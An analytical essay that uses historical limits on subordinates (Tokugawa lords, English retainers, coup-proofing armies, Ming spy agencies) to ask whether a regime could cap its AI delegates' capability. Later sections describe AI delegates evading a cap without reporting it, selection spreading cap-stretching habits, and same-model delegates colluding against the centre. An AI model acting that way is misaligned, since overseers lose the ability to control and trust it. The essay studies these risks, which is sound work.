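In the best-known account of such a limit, *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan largely abandoned firearms and went back to the sword, even though it may have had more guns than any European country by the late sixteenth century. He pointed to the shogunate's control over gunsmiths, whose orders dwindled, and to samurai who disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman. If Perrin was right, rival lords gave up a decisive technology for two centuries, which would be an encouraging precedent for a cap on the capabilities of AI delegates.

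Later historians found that Japan had many more guns than this story suggests. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how common they were in the countryside, where farmers used them to protect crops from boar and deer. The lords kept guns too. The shogunate's 1633 schedule of military duties required a lord with 100,000 koku to bring 350 guns if the shogun called him to war.

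Japan restricted and registered guns but kept them, and gunsmiths had little reason to improve them when nobody was fighting. Peace probably removed most of the demand for better guns, and the evidence doesn't support the idea that the lords surrendered a weapon they wanted.

### After the Americans came

Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within months the shogunate lifted the ban on large ships. It began building its own Western-style warship that October and had the Mito domain build another. Satsuma had begun one shortly before Perry came. It had asked for permission by citing the need to defend the Ryukyu Islands, which European ships had been visiting, so foreign pressure was already helping a lord get an exemption.

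In 1862 the shogunate cut the time lords had to spend in Edo to about 100 days every three years and let their families go home. When it tried to restore the old rule two years later, many lords ignored it. In January 1868 troops from Satsuma and Chōshū defeated the shogun's army near Kyoto, and the regime fell.

Japan is the most awkward case for the claim that internal rivalry pushes a regime's parts past agreed limits. The shogunate's caps on the lords' arms held for over two centuries without an external competitor, then failed within fifteen years of one arriving. The shogunate needed the lords' ships and guns against the foreigners, and once it had let them rearm, it couldn't control them.

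But Japan did not meet all the conditions of the claim. The shogunate didn't reward lords for outperforming each other, so a stronger army gained a lord nothing until he had a chance of overthrowing the shogunate. Two ministries with fixed budgets would not race in the upgrade game either. Japan is therefore weaker evidence that limits would hold under a centre that wants Energy and Transport to compete for money each year than under one that leaves their shares alone.

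### English lords and their liveries

English lords in the late Middle Ages paid local gentlemen for their service and gave out *liveries* (uniforms or badges that marked a man as theirs). A lord with many retainers could frighten a jury, protect his friends from prosecution or occupy a disputed manor. A neighbour who sent his men away would lose the next lawsuit, so lords had a reason to keep more retainers than the king allowed.

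The king contributed to the problem. When the House of Commons complained about badges in 1388, Richard II reportedly offered to give up his own if the lords would do the same, but they refused. In 1390 he issued an ordinance that allowed only the higher lords to give liveries, and only to household servants or to knights and esquires who had contracted to serve for life. Later that year he began handing out his own badge, a white hart, and by the end of the decade he had retained hundreds of archers from Cheshire. Henry IV, who deposed him in 1399, also limited the lords' badges while keeping his own.

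Edward IV's act of 1468 went further and banned lords from retaining anyone except household servants, estate officers and lawyers. The fine was £5 a month for each man, about what a labourer earned in a year. But the act made an exception for "lawful service", which lords could interpret broadly. William, Lord Hastings, Edward's chamberlain and close friend, retained about ninety men by written contract, many of them after 1468. In *Lord Hastings' Indentured Retainers* (1955), William Dunham argued that the exception made these contracts legal. Even if he was wrong, Edward was unlikely to prosecute Hastings, because he relied on him to hold the Midlands.

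Local courts enforced the rule poorly, because a powerful lord's retainers might sit on the jury. Civil war broke out in 1455 and returned several times over the next thirty years, with lords' retinues fighting on both sides.

Henry VII won the throne in battle in 1485. His act of 1504 banned keeping retainers without a royal licence, rewarded informers and let the king's council hear cases without juries. In 1507 a court convicted George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, of illegally keeping 471 men for about thirty months. At £5 per man per month, the fine came to more than £70,000, far beyond what he could pay. Henry settled for £5,000 in instalments, and Bergavenny had to promise not to enter Kent or the neighbouring counties without the king's permission.

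Henry also made lords sign bonds, which were promises to pay large sums if they misbehaved. The historian J. R. Lander found that 46 or 47 of the reign's 62 noble families were at some time at the king's mercy through bonds or similar threats. A bond worked rather like a hostage in Edo, since the king could ruin a lord without fighting him.

Retaining continued because Henry had almost no standing army and needed lords to bring men when he fought. He turned the limit on numbers into a system of permits, which he gave to lords he trusted. K. B. McFarlane and historians who followed him have questioned how much harm retainers did. They saw retaining as a normal part of politics that became violent mainly under weak kings. If they are right, the crown's weakness contributed more to the civil wars than breaches of the livery laws did.

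England also faced foreign interference. France and Burgundy both backed claimants to the throne, and Henry himself had invaded with French help. But lords wanted retainers mostly to use against their neighbours in local disputes, such as over a manor in Derbyshire, rather than to meet a threat from abroad.

### What separated the cases

| | Could the centre see a breach? | What restrained subordinates? | What could a breach win? | Was the centre a contestant? |
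|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rome before Augustus** | Yes | The Senate's votes on pay and commands | Wealth, safety and finally the state | Its leading members were |
| **Sudan** | Yes | A chain of command, mostly on paper | Money and control of the state | Yes, from 2019 |
| **Tokugawa Japan** | Usually | Hostages, inspections and confiscation | Very little before the 1860s | Yes, but by far the strongest |
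| **England before 1485** | Often | Fines that courts rarely imposed | Lawsuits, land and local power | Yes |
| **England under Henry VII** | Often, through informers | Bonds, licences and fines | The same, at much greater risk | Yes, and stronger than before |

Limits could fail even when breaches were visible. Everyone could see Caesar's legions and the RSF's trucks, and a livery was useless unless people saw it. The Senate and Burhan knew these forces were growing and approved the growth or let it continue. Like the American missile programmes, these cases therefore provide little evidence about secret breaches. The nearest exception is English retaining by private promise, without a badge, which Henry VII used paid informers to uncover.

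Hostages and inspections seem to have helped because they let the centre punish a breach early and easily. The shogun could ruin Fukushima over a castle wall. By contrast, the Senate didn't seriously try to take Caesar's army away until he had ten legions and more than eight years of victories, and Sudan's generals agreed to absorb the RSF when it was already about as dangerous as the army. In both Rome and Sudan, the subordinate went to war when he faced a deadline for giving up his force. The threat of abolition removes the usual reasons for restraint, as it does for a ministry facing closure. If a centre has let an illegal delegate grow for years, ordering its removal may therefore be more dangerous than leaving it alone.

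A centre can compete with its own subordinates and still hold them to limits. The shogun was a lord with land and soldiers like the others, but he had so much more of both that nobody could hope to match him. Augustus and Henry VII were also much stronger than any single subordinate, and their limits worked better than their predecessors' had. Equal rivals have the most reason to fight, and Burhan's army was only roughly equal to the RSF.

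No one can use four famous cases to estimate how often such limits fail. Historians write more about Caesar than about the many Roman governors who kept to the troops they had, and a limit that nobody challenges leaves few records. Even four cases drawn at random would be too few. If limits failed in only 20% of regimes, about 18% of such samples would still include two or more failures. If they failed in 80%, 59% of samples would include at least one regime where they held.

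In three of the countries the winner could also take over the state, a much larger prize than a ministry's share of next year's budget. Human soldiers also have loyalties and wages, which software may not. Augustus had to find land or money for over 300,000 men before he could safely shrink his army, whereas a centre might be able to switch off surplus AI delegates in an afternoon if their ministries let it.

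These cases also cannot separate one cause from another. Japan had hostages, inspections, fixed incomes, a dominant ruler and no foreign threat at the same time. The closest thing to a test came in 1862, when the shogunate released the hostages but did not change the lords' incomes. Its control collapsed within six years, but by then foreign warships were in its ports.

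## Does a ruler without outside enemies want weaker subordinates?

The Tokugawa shoguns disarmed their lords until American warships arrived and the shogunate needed the lords' guns. A singleton has no outside enemies, so its ruler doesn't need able subordinates for defense. It can put up with a badly run power grid and punish every upgrade to its subordinates' AI delegates. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that internal rivalry would break a capability cap.

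A ruler without outside enemies would still face threats at home. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly, 2022) cites figures showing that coups accounted for 35% of autocratic regime collapses between 1946 and 2010 and mass revolts for 25%, while foreign powers imposed fewer than one in twenty. Foreign wars also threaten autocrats indirectly, since those who lose them are more likely to fall. Even so, a ruler without foreign enemies would keep most of the dangers autocrats face but have much less reason to employ able people. Abler subordinates are both more useful and more dangerous to a ruler, a problem known as the *loyalty–competence trade-off*, and this ruler would have more reason to favour loyalty.

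### The dictator and his vizier

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) explains why ability might make a subordinate less loyal. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and ability in autocracies. A dictator hires a vizier, or chief minister, who may have to deal with a plotter. An able vizier is better at telling strong plotters from weak ones. He can use this skill to protect the dictator or to choose the right moment to betray him.

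Suppose half of all plotters are strong and succeed nine times in ten if the vizier helps them, while the rest succeed one time in ten. Compared with staying loyal, a successful betrayal leaves the vizier 100 points better off and a failed one leaves him 150 points worse off. A mediocre vizier can't tell the plotters apart, so he sees an even chance of success and an expected loss of 25, and he stays loyal. An able vizier may be no greedier, but he can recognise a strong plotter, and he joins him because he expects to gain 75.

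Harsher punishment does little to deter the vizier, because he expects to fail only one time in ten. The penalty would have to rise from 150 to more than 900 to stop him. The dictator could instead promise him more than 75 for staying loyal, but the vizier might doubt that the dictator would keep the promise once the danger had passed.

The dictator therefore has to weigh the value of an able vizier's work against the risk. Suppose he values his throne at 1,000, a plotter appears in 10% of years, and no plot succeeds without the vizier. With an able vizier, the dictator then has a 4.5% chance of losing the throne each year, an expected loss of 45 a year. If foreign enemies make the vizier's ability worth 60 a year, the dictator should hire him. If peace reduces that to 20, the dictator should choose the mediocre man.

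But peace might also make plots rarer. If plotters appeared in only 2% of years, the expected loss would fall to 9, and the able vizier would be worth hiring again. Egorov and Sonin expected weak and vulnerable dictators to choose mediocrity. A ruler who felt entirely safe would have little reason to cap anybody. So a lack of outside enemies favours a cap only if it reduces the ruler's need for ability more than it reduces his fear of betrayal.

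A later model by Egorov and Sonin suggests why a ruler with few threats might still be afraid. Repression makes his overthrow less likely but gives him more to lose if it happens, so he puts more weight on loyalty. In the example, if he values his throne at 5,000 instead of 1,000 because losing it means death, a plot in 2% of years again means a loss of 45. A fallen world ruler would also have no foreign country to flee to.

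These numbers are invented. One of the two economists called the original a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013) and said such models are often impractical for precise estimates.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, looks instead at subordinates' other options. A talented official may expect the next ruler to employ him too, while a mediocre one depends on the present ruler. Mattingly mentions a study by Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel that fits this idea. In autocratic Argentina, the least capable army officers joined the secret police, partly because they had poor career prospects elsewhere. An AI delegate might have no prospects elsewhere if a new ruler would switch it off, but its minister might have some.

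### Promotions in the Chinese army

Mattingly tested whether rulers value ability differently when their enemies change. He collected the careers of 1,231 senior officers in China's People's Liberation Army and focused on 674 from 1978 to 2019. He mainly examined which officers became full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 members. He counted officers as tied to a top leader if they had served in the same military region while that leader held a post there. He measured professional ability by degrees from a university or military academy and by combat experience since 1949.

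When each factor was considered separately, officers with ties to a top leader were 19 percentage points more likely to reach the committee, those with a degree were 13 points more likely, and those with combat experience were 31 points more likely. China's leaders evidently wanted both loyalty and ability, but the balance between the two shifted with the threat they faced. Around the protests and leadership splits of the late 1980s and the downfall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012, 39% of the generals on the committee had ties to a top leader, compared with 21% at other times. Around 1997, when China and the United States were in confrontation over Taiwan, 23% had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6% in periods without a foreign threat.

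A singleton would never face a foreign threat. If its centre chose subordinates as China's leaders chose officers, it would put less value on proven ability. But the main test includes only one foreign threat, that of 1997, and the higher percentage of veterans could simply mean that more of them were senior enough by then. Mattingly partly answers this by showing that, among officers eligible for promotion, combat experience also improved their chances more at that time.

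Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced Mattingly's main results, then used other data to decide which periods were threatening. The domestic result changed substantially, including in direction. The foreign result kept its direction more consistently, though its size varied. Mattingly (2024), in *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, questioned the quality of their data and argued that identifying a threat requires knowledge of the country. The foreign result is the more robust of the two and matters more for the singleton.

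Both measures of ability are loose. An officer may have fought in Vietnam and still be a poor general, and a degree mostly shows that he can pass a course. A capability cap would limit what a delegate can do, which is much closer to what Mattingly wanted to measure. He points out that the army keeps records of how officers perform in exercises, but outsiders can't see them.

Ability can also help a subordinate's career until it frightens the ruler. Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *Networks of coercion*, mapped ties between Chinese civilian leaders and 34,140 officers from 1927 to 2014. Civilians with strong military ties were more likely to join the Central Committee but less likely to join the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the very top. This was particularly true of those outside the leader's network. A centre might similarly let a minor ministry have a strong AI delegate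 but refuse one to a minister who is already powerful.

### Armies kept weak on purpose

*Coup-proofing* means organising a state's forces so that they can't easily overthrow its ruler. RAND (2025) lists fragmented command and promotion by loyalty instead of merit among the usual methods, and notes that leaders may accept a worse army in return for this protection.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines how fear of coups affects an army's performance in battle, comparing North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq in their war of 1980–88. For each army, she looked at promotions, training, command and the flow of information, and at whether units could carry out basic tactics and complex operations in battle. Regimes that feared coups promoted politically reliable officers, limited realistic training, kept decisions at the top and discouraged commanders from talking to each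 other. Their units generally fought worse, even when they had good weapons.

Iraq is the most useful case because the ruler stayed the same while his fears changed. Saddam Hussein began the war with Iran with an army organised to prevent coups. After serious defeats, especially Iran's capture of the Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave commanders more freedom and let selected units train properly. Those units fought much better in 1988. Saddam had in effect limited his own army's ability to fight, and he relaxed those limits because a foreign enemy was winning, a choice that a ruler with no foreign enemy would never face.

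Talmadge's measure is closer to capability than Mattingly's, because she looked at how units performed in battle. But their performance also depended on the enemy, the terrain and the soldiers' willingness to fight.

An outside enemy can also make a strong army safer for its ruler. Mattingly cites a 2015 argument by Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev that a greater external threat can make a strong military more loyal if the army and ruler assess the threat in the same way. Without the threat, the ruler would have less need for able subordinates, and they might also be less loyal.

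Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that some leaders protect themselves from coups without lowering the quality of their officers. The Chinese Communist Party, for instance, places political commissars beside commanders to watch them. The equivalent for AI delegates would be close monitoring instead of a low cap on their capability, if the centre could manage it.

### Setting subordinates against each other

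The evidence so far suggests that the ruler would enforce the cap. But rulers who fear their subordinates often also make them compete with each other.

Sheena Greitens's *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) compares Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea during the Cold War. She argues that rulers who mainly fear a coup split their security services into rival bodies and recruit from a narrow group, while rulers who mainly fear a popular uprising build a unified service that draws on more of society. Split services share less information and know less about the population, so they tend to use violence less selectively. She treats capability as something like good intelligence-gathering, and infers it largely from how the services were organised and whom they hurt.

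In South Korea, President Park Chung-hee's intelligence chief and the head of his bodyguard competed bitterly for influence over him. In October 1979 the intelligence chief shot Park and the bodyguard chief dead over dinner. Rivalry was not his only motive, since he and the bodyguard chief also disagreed about how harshly to treat protesters. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Greitens's book, Joseph Wright objected that she treats the design of security services as the ruler's decision alone, when the services anticipate attempts to constrain them and react. The objection also applies to a cap on AI delegates, because ministries may begin preparing for one before the centre announces it.

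James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built armies parallel to their regular ones, along with several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another. A parallel army can be smaller than the regular one, as long as it can hold off disloyal troops near the capital.

But the ruler then has a second army to worry about. In Syria, President Hafez al-Assad relied on the Defence Companies, a heavily armed force under his brother Rifaat. When Hafez fell ill, Rifaat tried to take power, and in 1984 his troops faced units loyal to Hafez in the streets of Damascus. Iraq's Republican Guard began as a small force to protect the regime and grew into the best-equipped part of the army during the war with Iran. By the 1990s Saddam Hussein also had a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect him from the Republican Guard.

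### Do counterweights work?

Three countries are too few to show whether counterweight forces generally keep rulers in power. The political scientist Erica De Bruin assembled a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 (De Bruin 2021). It records how each force was commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed, so it is good evidence of how many potential rivals an army had. It doesn't measure how able those rivals were or whether any of them exceeded a limit.

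*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that counterweights made coup attempts less likely to succeed but no rarer. A ruler who created a new force was more likely to face an attempt the following year. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin also studied 16 attempts closely, 12 of which failed. Counterweights helped mainly because some of their members resisted the plotters. They had good reason to resist, since a new regime might disband them.

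According to the summary of De Bruin's 2020 book, the extra coup attempts stem from resentment among army officers when forces outside the army "compete for arms and recruits". In Ghana, officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 complained that his presidential guard was better equipped than they were. The type of force seems to matter. Across countries, new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Ghana doesn't fit this pattern, since the officers there resented a presidential guard.

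According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin warns that she can't rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was unimpressed by how well counterweights prevent coups and wanted to see whether her results held with other measures. Counterweights may still protect the ruler personally. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters were less likely to capture a leader who had already created a presidential guard.

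Counterweights also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Sudan's war between its army and the force that Bashir built up beside it is a recent example. So a ruler who wants protection from one strong subordinate may end up with two who distrust each other and each have a reason to want better weapons.

### The Ming emperors' spies

The emperors of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) kept adding agencies to watch existing ones. In 1382 the dynasty's founder, the Hongwu Emperor, created the Embroidered Uniform Guard, a bodyguard that could arrest and question officials. He took away its judicial powers five years later because it had abused them. The Yongle Emperor, who had seized the throne from his nephew, restored them. In 1420 he added the Eastern Depot, run by palace eunuchs, which spied on officials and on the Guard.

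In 1477 the Chenghua Emperor set up a Western Depot under the eunuch Wang Zhi. According to the dynasty's official history, it had twice as many agents as the Eastern Depot. The same history describes how Shang Ming, the head of the Eastern Depot, caught a thief and received a rich reward. Wang was angry that Shang hadn't told him. Frightened, Shang reported that Wang had leaked palace secrets, and Wang fell from favour. The emperor closed the Western Depot in 1482. It reopened under the Zhengde Emperor, whose favourite, the eunuch Liu Jin, then added an Inner Depot to watch the other two. The Western and Inner Depots closed after Liu's execution in 1510.

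The rivalry gave the emperor information, since Shang had good reason to find out what Wang was hiding. It also increased the number of agents, though no foreign threat required more. The Ming had dangerous Mongol neighbours, but the depots focused mostly on people inside the empire. The emperors added these agents themselves, so the depots aren't an example of units breaking a limit.

The palace had something closer to a capability cap. The official history reports that Hongwu forbade eunuchs to learn to read, so that they couldn't meddle in government. The ban may never have been complete. In 1426 his great-grandson, the Xuande Emperor, opened a palace school where scholars taught young eunuchs. He probably wanted help with his paperwork, but literate eunuchs also gave later emperors an alternative to the ministers who drafted imperial replies. Nobody had to break the ban, because the ruler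 dropped it himself when he found capable eunuchs useful.

### A low cap and a hard contest

The same fear can lead a ruler to weaken his subordinates and to set them against each other, so a singleton might well have both a low cap and counterweights. The cap could make counterweights unnecessary, since weak subordinates need less balancing, but rulers with weak armies don't seem to have used counterweights much less than other rulers did. De Bruin found only a weak correlation between an army's strength and its ruler's use of counterweights.

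Lowering the cap would not by itself reduce a ministry's incentive to upgrade. Only relative capability matters in the earlier upgrade game, so if the centre cut both delegates from 1 to 0.5, a ministry that alone went back to 1 would still raise its share from 45 to 60. The upgrade would probably cost less, because the ministry would only have to restore a system it used to run. If the cost fell from 5 to 2, the net gain would rise from 10 to 13. With a fine of 45, the centre would have to catch about 29% of breaches to deter them, instead of 22%. A lower cap would still start the race further from the level at which delegates become dangerous.

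Even a low cap would be harder to enforce if the centre were using the ministries to check one another. Suppose it relies on Transport's delegate to monitor Energy's, then discovers that Energy's has become twice as capable. The centre can punish Energy or let Transport catch up. If it fears Energy, it may let Transport catch up, and it will then have raised the cap to keep the two balanced, even without a foreign enemy.

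A ruler as dominant as the Tokugawa shoguns would have less need for such balancing. A human ruler could try to copy them by keeping the most capable AI for himself, but he would then have to worry more about that AI than about any ministry's AI.

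## Would AI subordinates have rival interests at all?

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the vizier betrays the dictator because he has something to gain. The ministers, generals and eunuchs in the historical cases all had careers and lives to protect, but an AI delegate might have neither. If all the delegates shared the centre's goals, they would have no rival interests, and the first step of the claim would fail.

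### Copies of one trusted mind

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made an early version of this argument about emulated people: software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An emulation's owner could save it at a chosen moment and start any number of copies from that state, all with the same initial loyalties. A ruler could therefore test some copies exhaustively, through staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and trust the rest based on the results.

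The copies might still change as they gained different experiences. Shulman's answer was that they could agree in advance to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. He used the term *superorganism* for a group of emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Billions of like-minded copies could staff a bureaucracy, an army and a police force, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. In the contest models, the threat to abolish a ministry makes the race hard to stop, but that threat would matter little to a copy that already expected to be deleted soon.

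Some minds might agree to this. Shulman pointed out that people disagree about what survival requires. A survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. A ruler would only need to find one suitable person, since all the copies would start with that person's outlook.

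In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make a broader case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Many coups succeed because people the regime depends on, such as soldiers, either launch them or fail to stop them. This kind of revolt would disappear if AI systems that shared the regime's goal did all the essential work. They think an institution built this way could pursue its goal for millions of years. They argue only that this is feasible, and they assume a way to give AI systems the intended goals, which they say nobody has found yet.

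They are less sure that the goals would stay the same. An AI system has to learn on the job, and learning might shift its values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. The regime could reset systems often. Where a task needs a long memory, systems that have spent less time on it could supervise the ones doing the work. Several copies could decide a question independently and go with the majority. If each of five copies has an independent 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that three or more have drifted is about 0.1%. But the vote doesn't help if running the same grid shifted the values of all five in the same way.

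The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied a similar idea to companies. Large companies have many advantages, but the cost of getting people to work together rises faster than their number, so companies stop growing at some point. Much of this cost arises because people want different things. Managers have to monitor their staff, for example, and staff withhold useful information. A company whose workers were all AGI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid nearly all of that part of the cost. The post even suggests that copies of one AGI might be the most efficient way to run a whole economy. Bostrom had earlier argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI system's parts need not have preferences of their own, in which case it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe.

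The money that Energy and Transport spend on petitions and flattering statistics is a cost of this kind. If Wei Dai is right, a singleton with suitable delegates would save most of it.

### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson thought Shulman had claimed far too much. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he observed that both evolution and human organisations achieve a lot of value sharing on small scales and much less on large ones. Values are more unified in one brain than in a family, and in a firm than in a nation. He took this as a sign that sharing values gets harder as a group grows.

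Hanson also argued that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly, because many other factors matter. Wei Dai searched for a list of those factors and asked Hanson for one, but never got an answer. The AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested one factor in a comment on Wei Dai's post. In the large companies where he had worked, his goals didn't clash with the company's, but its plan was too big and complicated for him to understand. Wei Dai replied that a company could let its divisions run almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who steps in only where joint action is worthwhile. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests cause most coordination problems.

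A small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) supports Hanson on this point. The researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although both models had the same aim, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. But drivers have only seconds to react, while two ministries planning next year's work would have time to talk.

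Hanson's other objections are about adaptation. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge, and it could take a lot of work to find and correct this. Relying on short-lived copies of one mind would avoid the problem but slow innovation. A copy that spends years running the power grid gets better at it, and its skills may be hard to merge with those of a copy that has spent years on railways. A regime that uses one version for everything may therefore do each job worse.

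Wei Dai thought this trade-off would be harsher for emulated people than for AI systems designed from scratch, because copies of an AGI could specialise and "probably" still share the same values. The claim about shared values is a guess, and whether AI subordinates would have rival interests depends heavily on it.

Finnveden and colleagues offer an answer that suits a singleton better. A dominant institution can tolerate slow and wasteful safeguards because it can stop anyone else from using the systems that would outcompete its own. The drawbacks Hanson describes might ruin a company with competitors or a state with enemies, but a regime that caps its delegates' capability has already decided to give up some performance for safety, and it might accept slower innovation for the same reason. His point about values drifting apart is harder to dismiss, since even a very cautious regime needs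 delegates that know its grid.

Hanson did expect workers copied from one intensely trained emulation to agree on values more easily, and so to coordinate "a bit better." But he saw no reason why this should lead to much more coordination on larger scales, and a world government would operate on nearly the largest scale possible.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whom or what the delegates serve, and a regime could settle that in several ways.

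### Human ministers with AI delegates

Suppose human ministers each have a copy of the same AI model that obeys its minister perfectly. The delegates have no ambitions, but the ministers do, so the upgrade game is unchanged. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning AI agents with different people doesn't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Wei Dai's savings also depend on every worker being loyal to the chief executive. If workers are loyal to the heads of their own divisions instead, most of the old costs return.

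The evidence about human officials therefore applies fairly directly to this kind of regime. AI delegates might even make a breach easier. A minister who relies on human staff needs engineers and clerks to carry out a forbidden upgrade, and any of them could refuse or inform the centre. Finnveden and colleagues describe how AI could free a ruler from depending on human supporters, and it would do the same for his ministers.

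The centre could instead lend each ministry a delegate that stays loyal to the centre. Such a delegate would follow the energy minister's orders about power stations but would refuse to help with an upgrade and would report him for trying. This would be a strong protection if it worked. But the minister would know that the delegate could report on him, and he might keep sensitive work for his human staff or for an AI system that the centre didn't know about.

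### Delegates with identical goals

Even if copies of one AI model ran the ministries without human ministers, they might not all want the same outcome. Hammond and colleagues distinguish *identical* goals from *symmetric* ones. Two people who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals, while teammates who win or lose together have identical ones. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem for emulated humans, since each copy of a person might pursue its own happiness and end up in conflict with the others. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that emulations who all believed the individual is paramount would not make much of a superorganism.

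If both delegates care only about the regime as a whole, each prefers to comply whatever the other does, and the centre doesn't need a fine. This is because the ministries have 90 between them if both comply, 85 if one upgrades and 80 if both do.

When better delegates also do better work, however, two delegates with identical goals can each sincerely ask for an upgrade because they know different things. Suppose a better delegate would benefit the regime by 12 in Energy and 14 in Transport. The danger from one upgraded delegate reduces the total benefit by 5, but the danger from two reduces it by 20 because they could do much more harm together. Energy's delegate knows its own figure but not that Transport is also considering an upgrade, and it correctly calculates that its upgrade alone would leave the regime 7 better off. Transport's delegate likewise calculates a gain of 9. If both go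 ahead, the regime gains only 6, less than it would from either upgrade alone.

This would look just like a race from outside, but the two delegates can end it by comparing figures. Energy's delegate would see that the regime does best if only Transport upgrades, and it would withdraw its request. It would have no reason to exaggerate, because falsely claiming 16 would lead to a worse result by its own standards. A rival ministry would have good reason to claim 16. Wei Dai likewise argues that copies of one AGI can learn each other's private information just by asking, which people with different values often can't do.

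Honest figures can still be wrong, since a delegate that works only on the grid may overestimate the risk of blackouts, just as human staff would. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a remedy for difficult decisions like this. The regime could start several new copies of the AI that have worked for neither ministry, brief each one differently, and let them discuss the question. This would take time and computing power, but it would probably use fewer resources than a race.

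Rivalry therefore seems very unlikely to break a cap in a regime like this. The delegates might still agree that the cap is a mistake. If they share the centre's goal, they will say so and let the centre decide. But if their common goal differs from the centre's even slightly, they may all have a reason to evade the cap and no reason to report it. A ruler who staffs his whole government with copies of one saved state therefore depends heavily on having tested it properly.

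### Delegates rewarded on local measures

Many regimes would probably give each delegate narrower goals. Even if the centre wanted its delegates to care about the whole regime, it would struggle to tell how much of a good year was due to Energy and how much to Transport. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Hammond and colleagues note that it gets harder when several agents are learning at once. It is much easier to train Energy's delegate to prevent blackouts and Transport's to make the trains run on time.

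Each delegate will then do better on its own measure if it has more money and computing power, so the two will compete for them. Shah expected AI services optimised for particular tasks to have conflicts of interest with each other, and Wei Dai agreed. Like Niskanen's bureaucrats, these delegates would seek larger budgets, though they would not earn salaries.

Selection could make the rivalry stronger over time, even if training did not. Hammond and colleagues explain that training is only one of the forces that shape AI systems. People also decide which systems to use, copy, ban or replace, and the traits that survive these decisions become more common. If the centre rewards successful delegates with more computing power and more copies, it will spread whatever made them successful, including traits it did not intend to encourage.

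Suppose one delegate in ten has a habit of interpreting the cap generously, and this raises its score by 10%. Each year the centre shares out the next year's copies in proportion to score. The ratio of delegates with the habit to those without it then grows by 10% a year, even if no individual delegate becomes greedier. Half of all delegates will have the habit after about 23 years, and 93% after 50. If the centre shares out copies monthly instead, half will have it in less than two years.

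Shulman worried about a harsher version of this, in which unrestrained competition could force everyone to adopt an alteration that might make emulations more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values. He saw a singleton as a way to escape that pressure. But a singleton that divides computing power by score recreates a milder form of it within its own government.

Resets could stop the process by making every new copy from the original saved state instead of from last year's winners. Delegates could then not pass on their habits through copying, but the regime would lose what the winners had learned, as Hanson predicted. A ministry would also keep its records, tools and standing instructions, which can carry habits too. For example, a new copy that starts work by reading ten years of successful requests for exemptions may well write another one. Hammond and colleagues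 mention that prompts, the written instructions given to language models, can evolve much faster than the models themselves.

The centre could also try to select against the habit, for example by lowering the score of any delegate that asks for an upgrade. This would favour delegates that don't seek upgrades, but also those that get them without asking. A regime that runs on local measures therefore comes closest to what the claim describes, even if it has no human ministers.

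### When rivals run the same model

A centre that worries about races might worry less if its ministries all use the same model. But similar delegates can also *collude*, meaning cooperate against the centre's wishes, even if their goals aren't identical.

A delegate in the upgrade game might reason that the other delegate thinks just as it does and will probably make the same choice, so if it upgrades, both probably will. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to hold back. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should take such a correlation into account, while under *causal decision theory* it should not, because its choice doesn't cause the other one.

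Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn the first kind of reasoning into a formula, where b is the chance that the other player will switch if you do. Suppose both delegates are complying and Energy's considers an upgrade. If it upgrades, it gets 40 if Transport's does too, which has probability b, and 55 otherwise. This averages 55 − 15b, which is less than the 45 it gets by complying whenever b is above 2/3. Two delegates that both put b above 2/3 will therefore keep to the cap, even if the centre can't detect a breach and they will never meet again.

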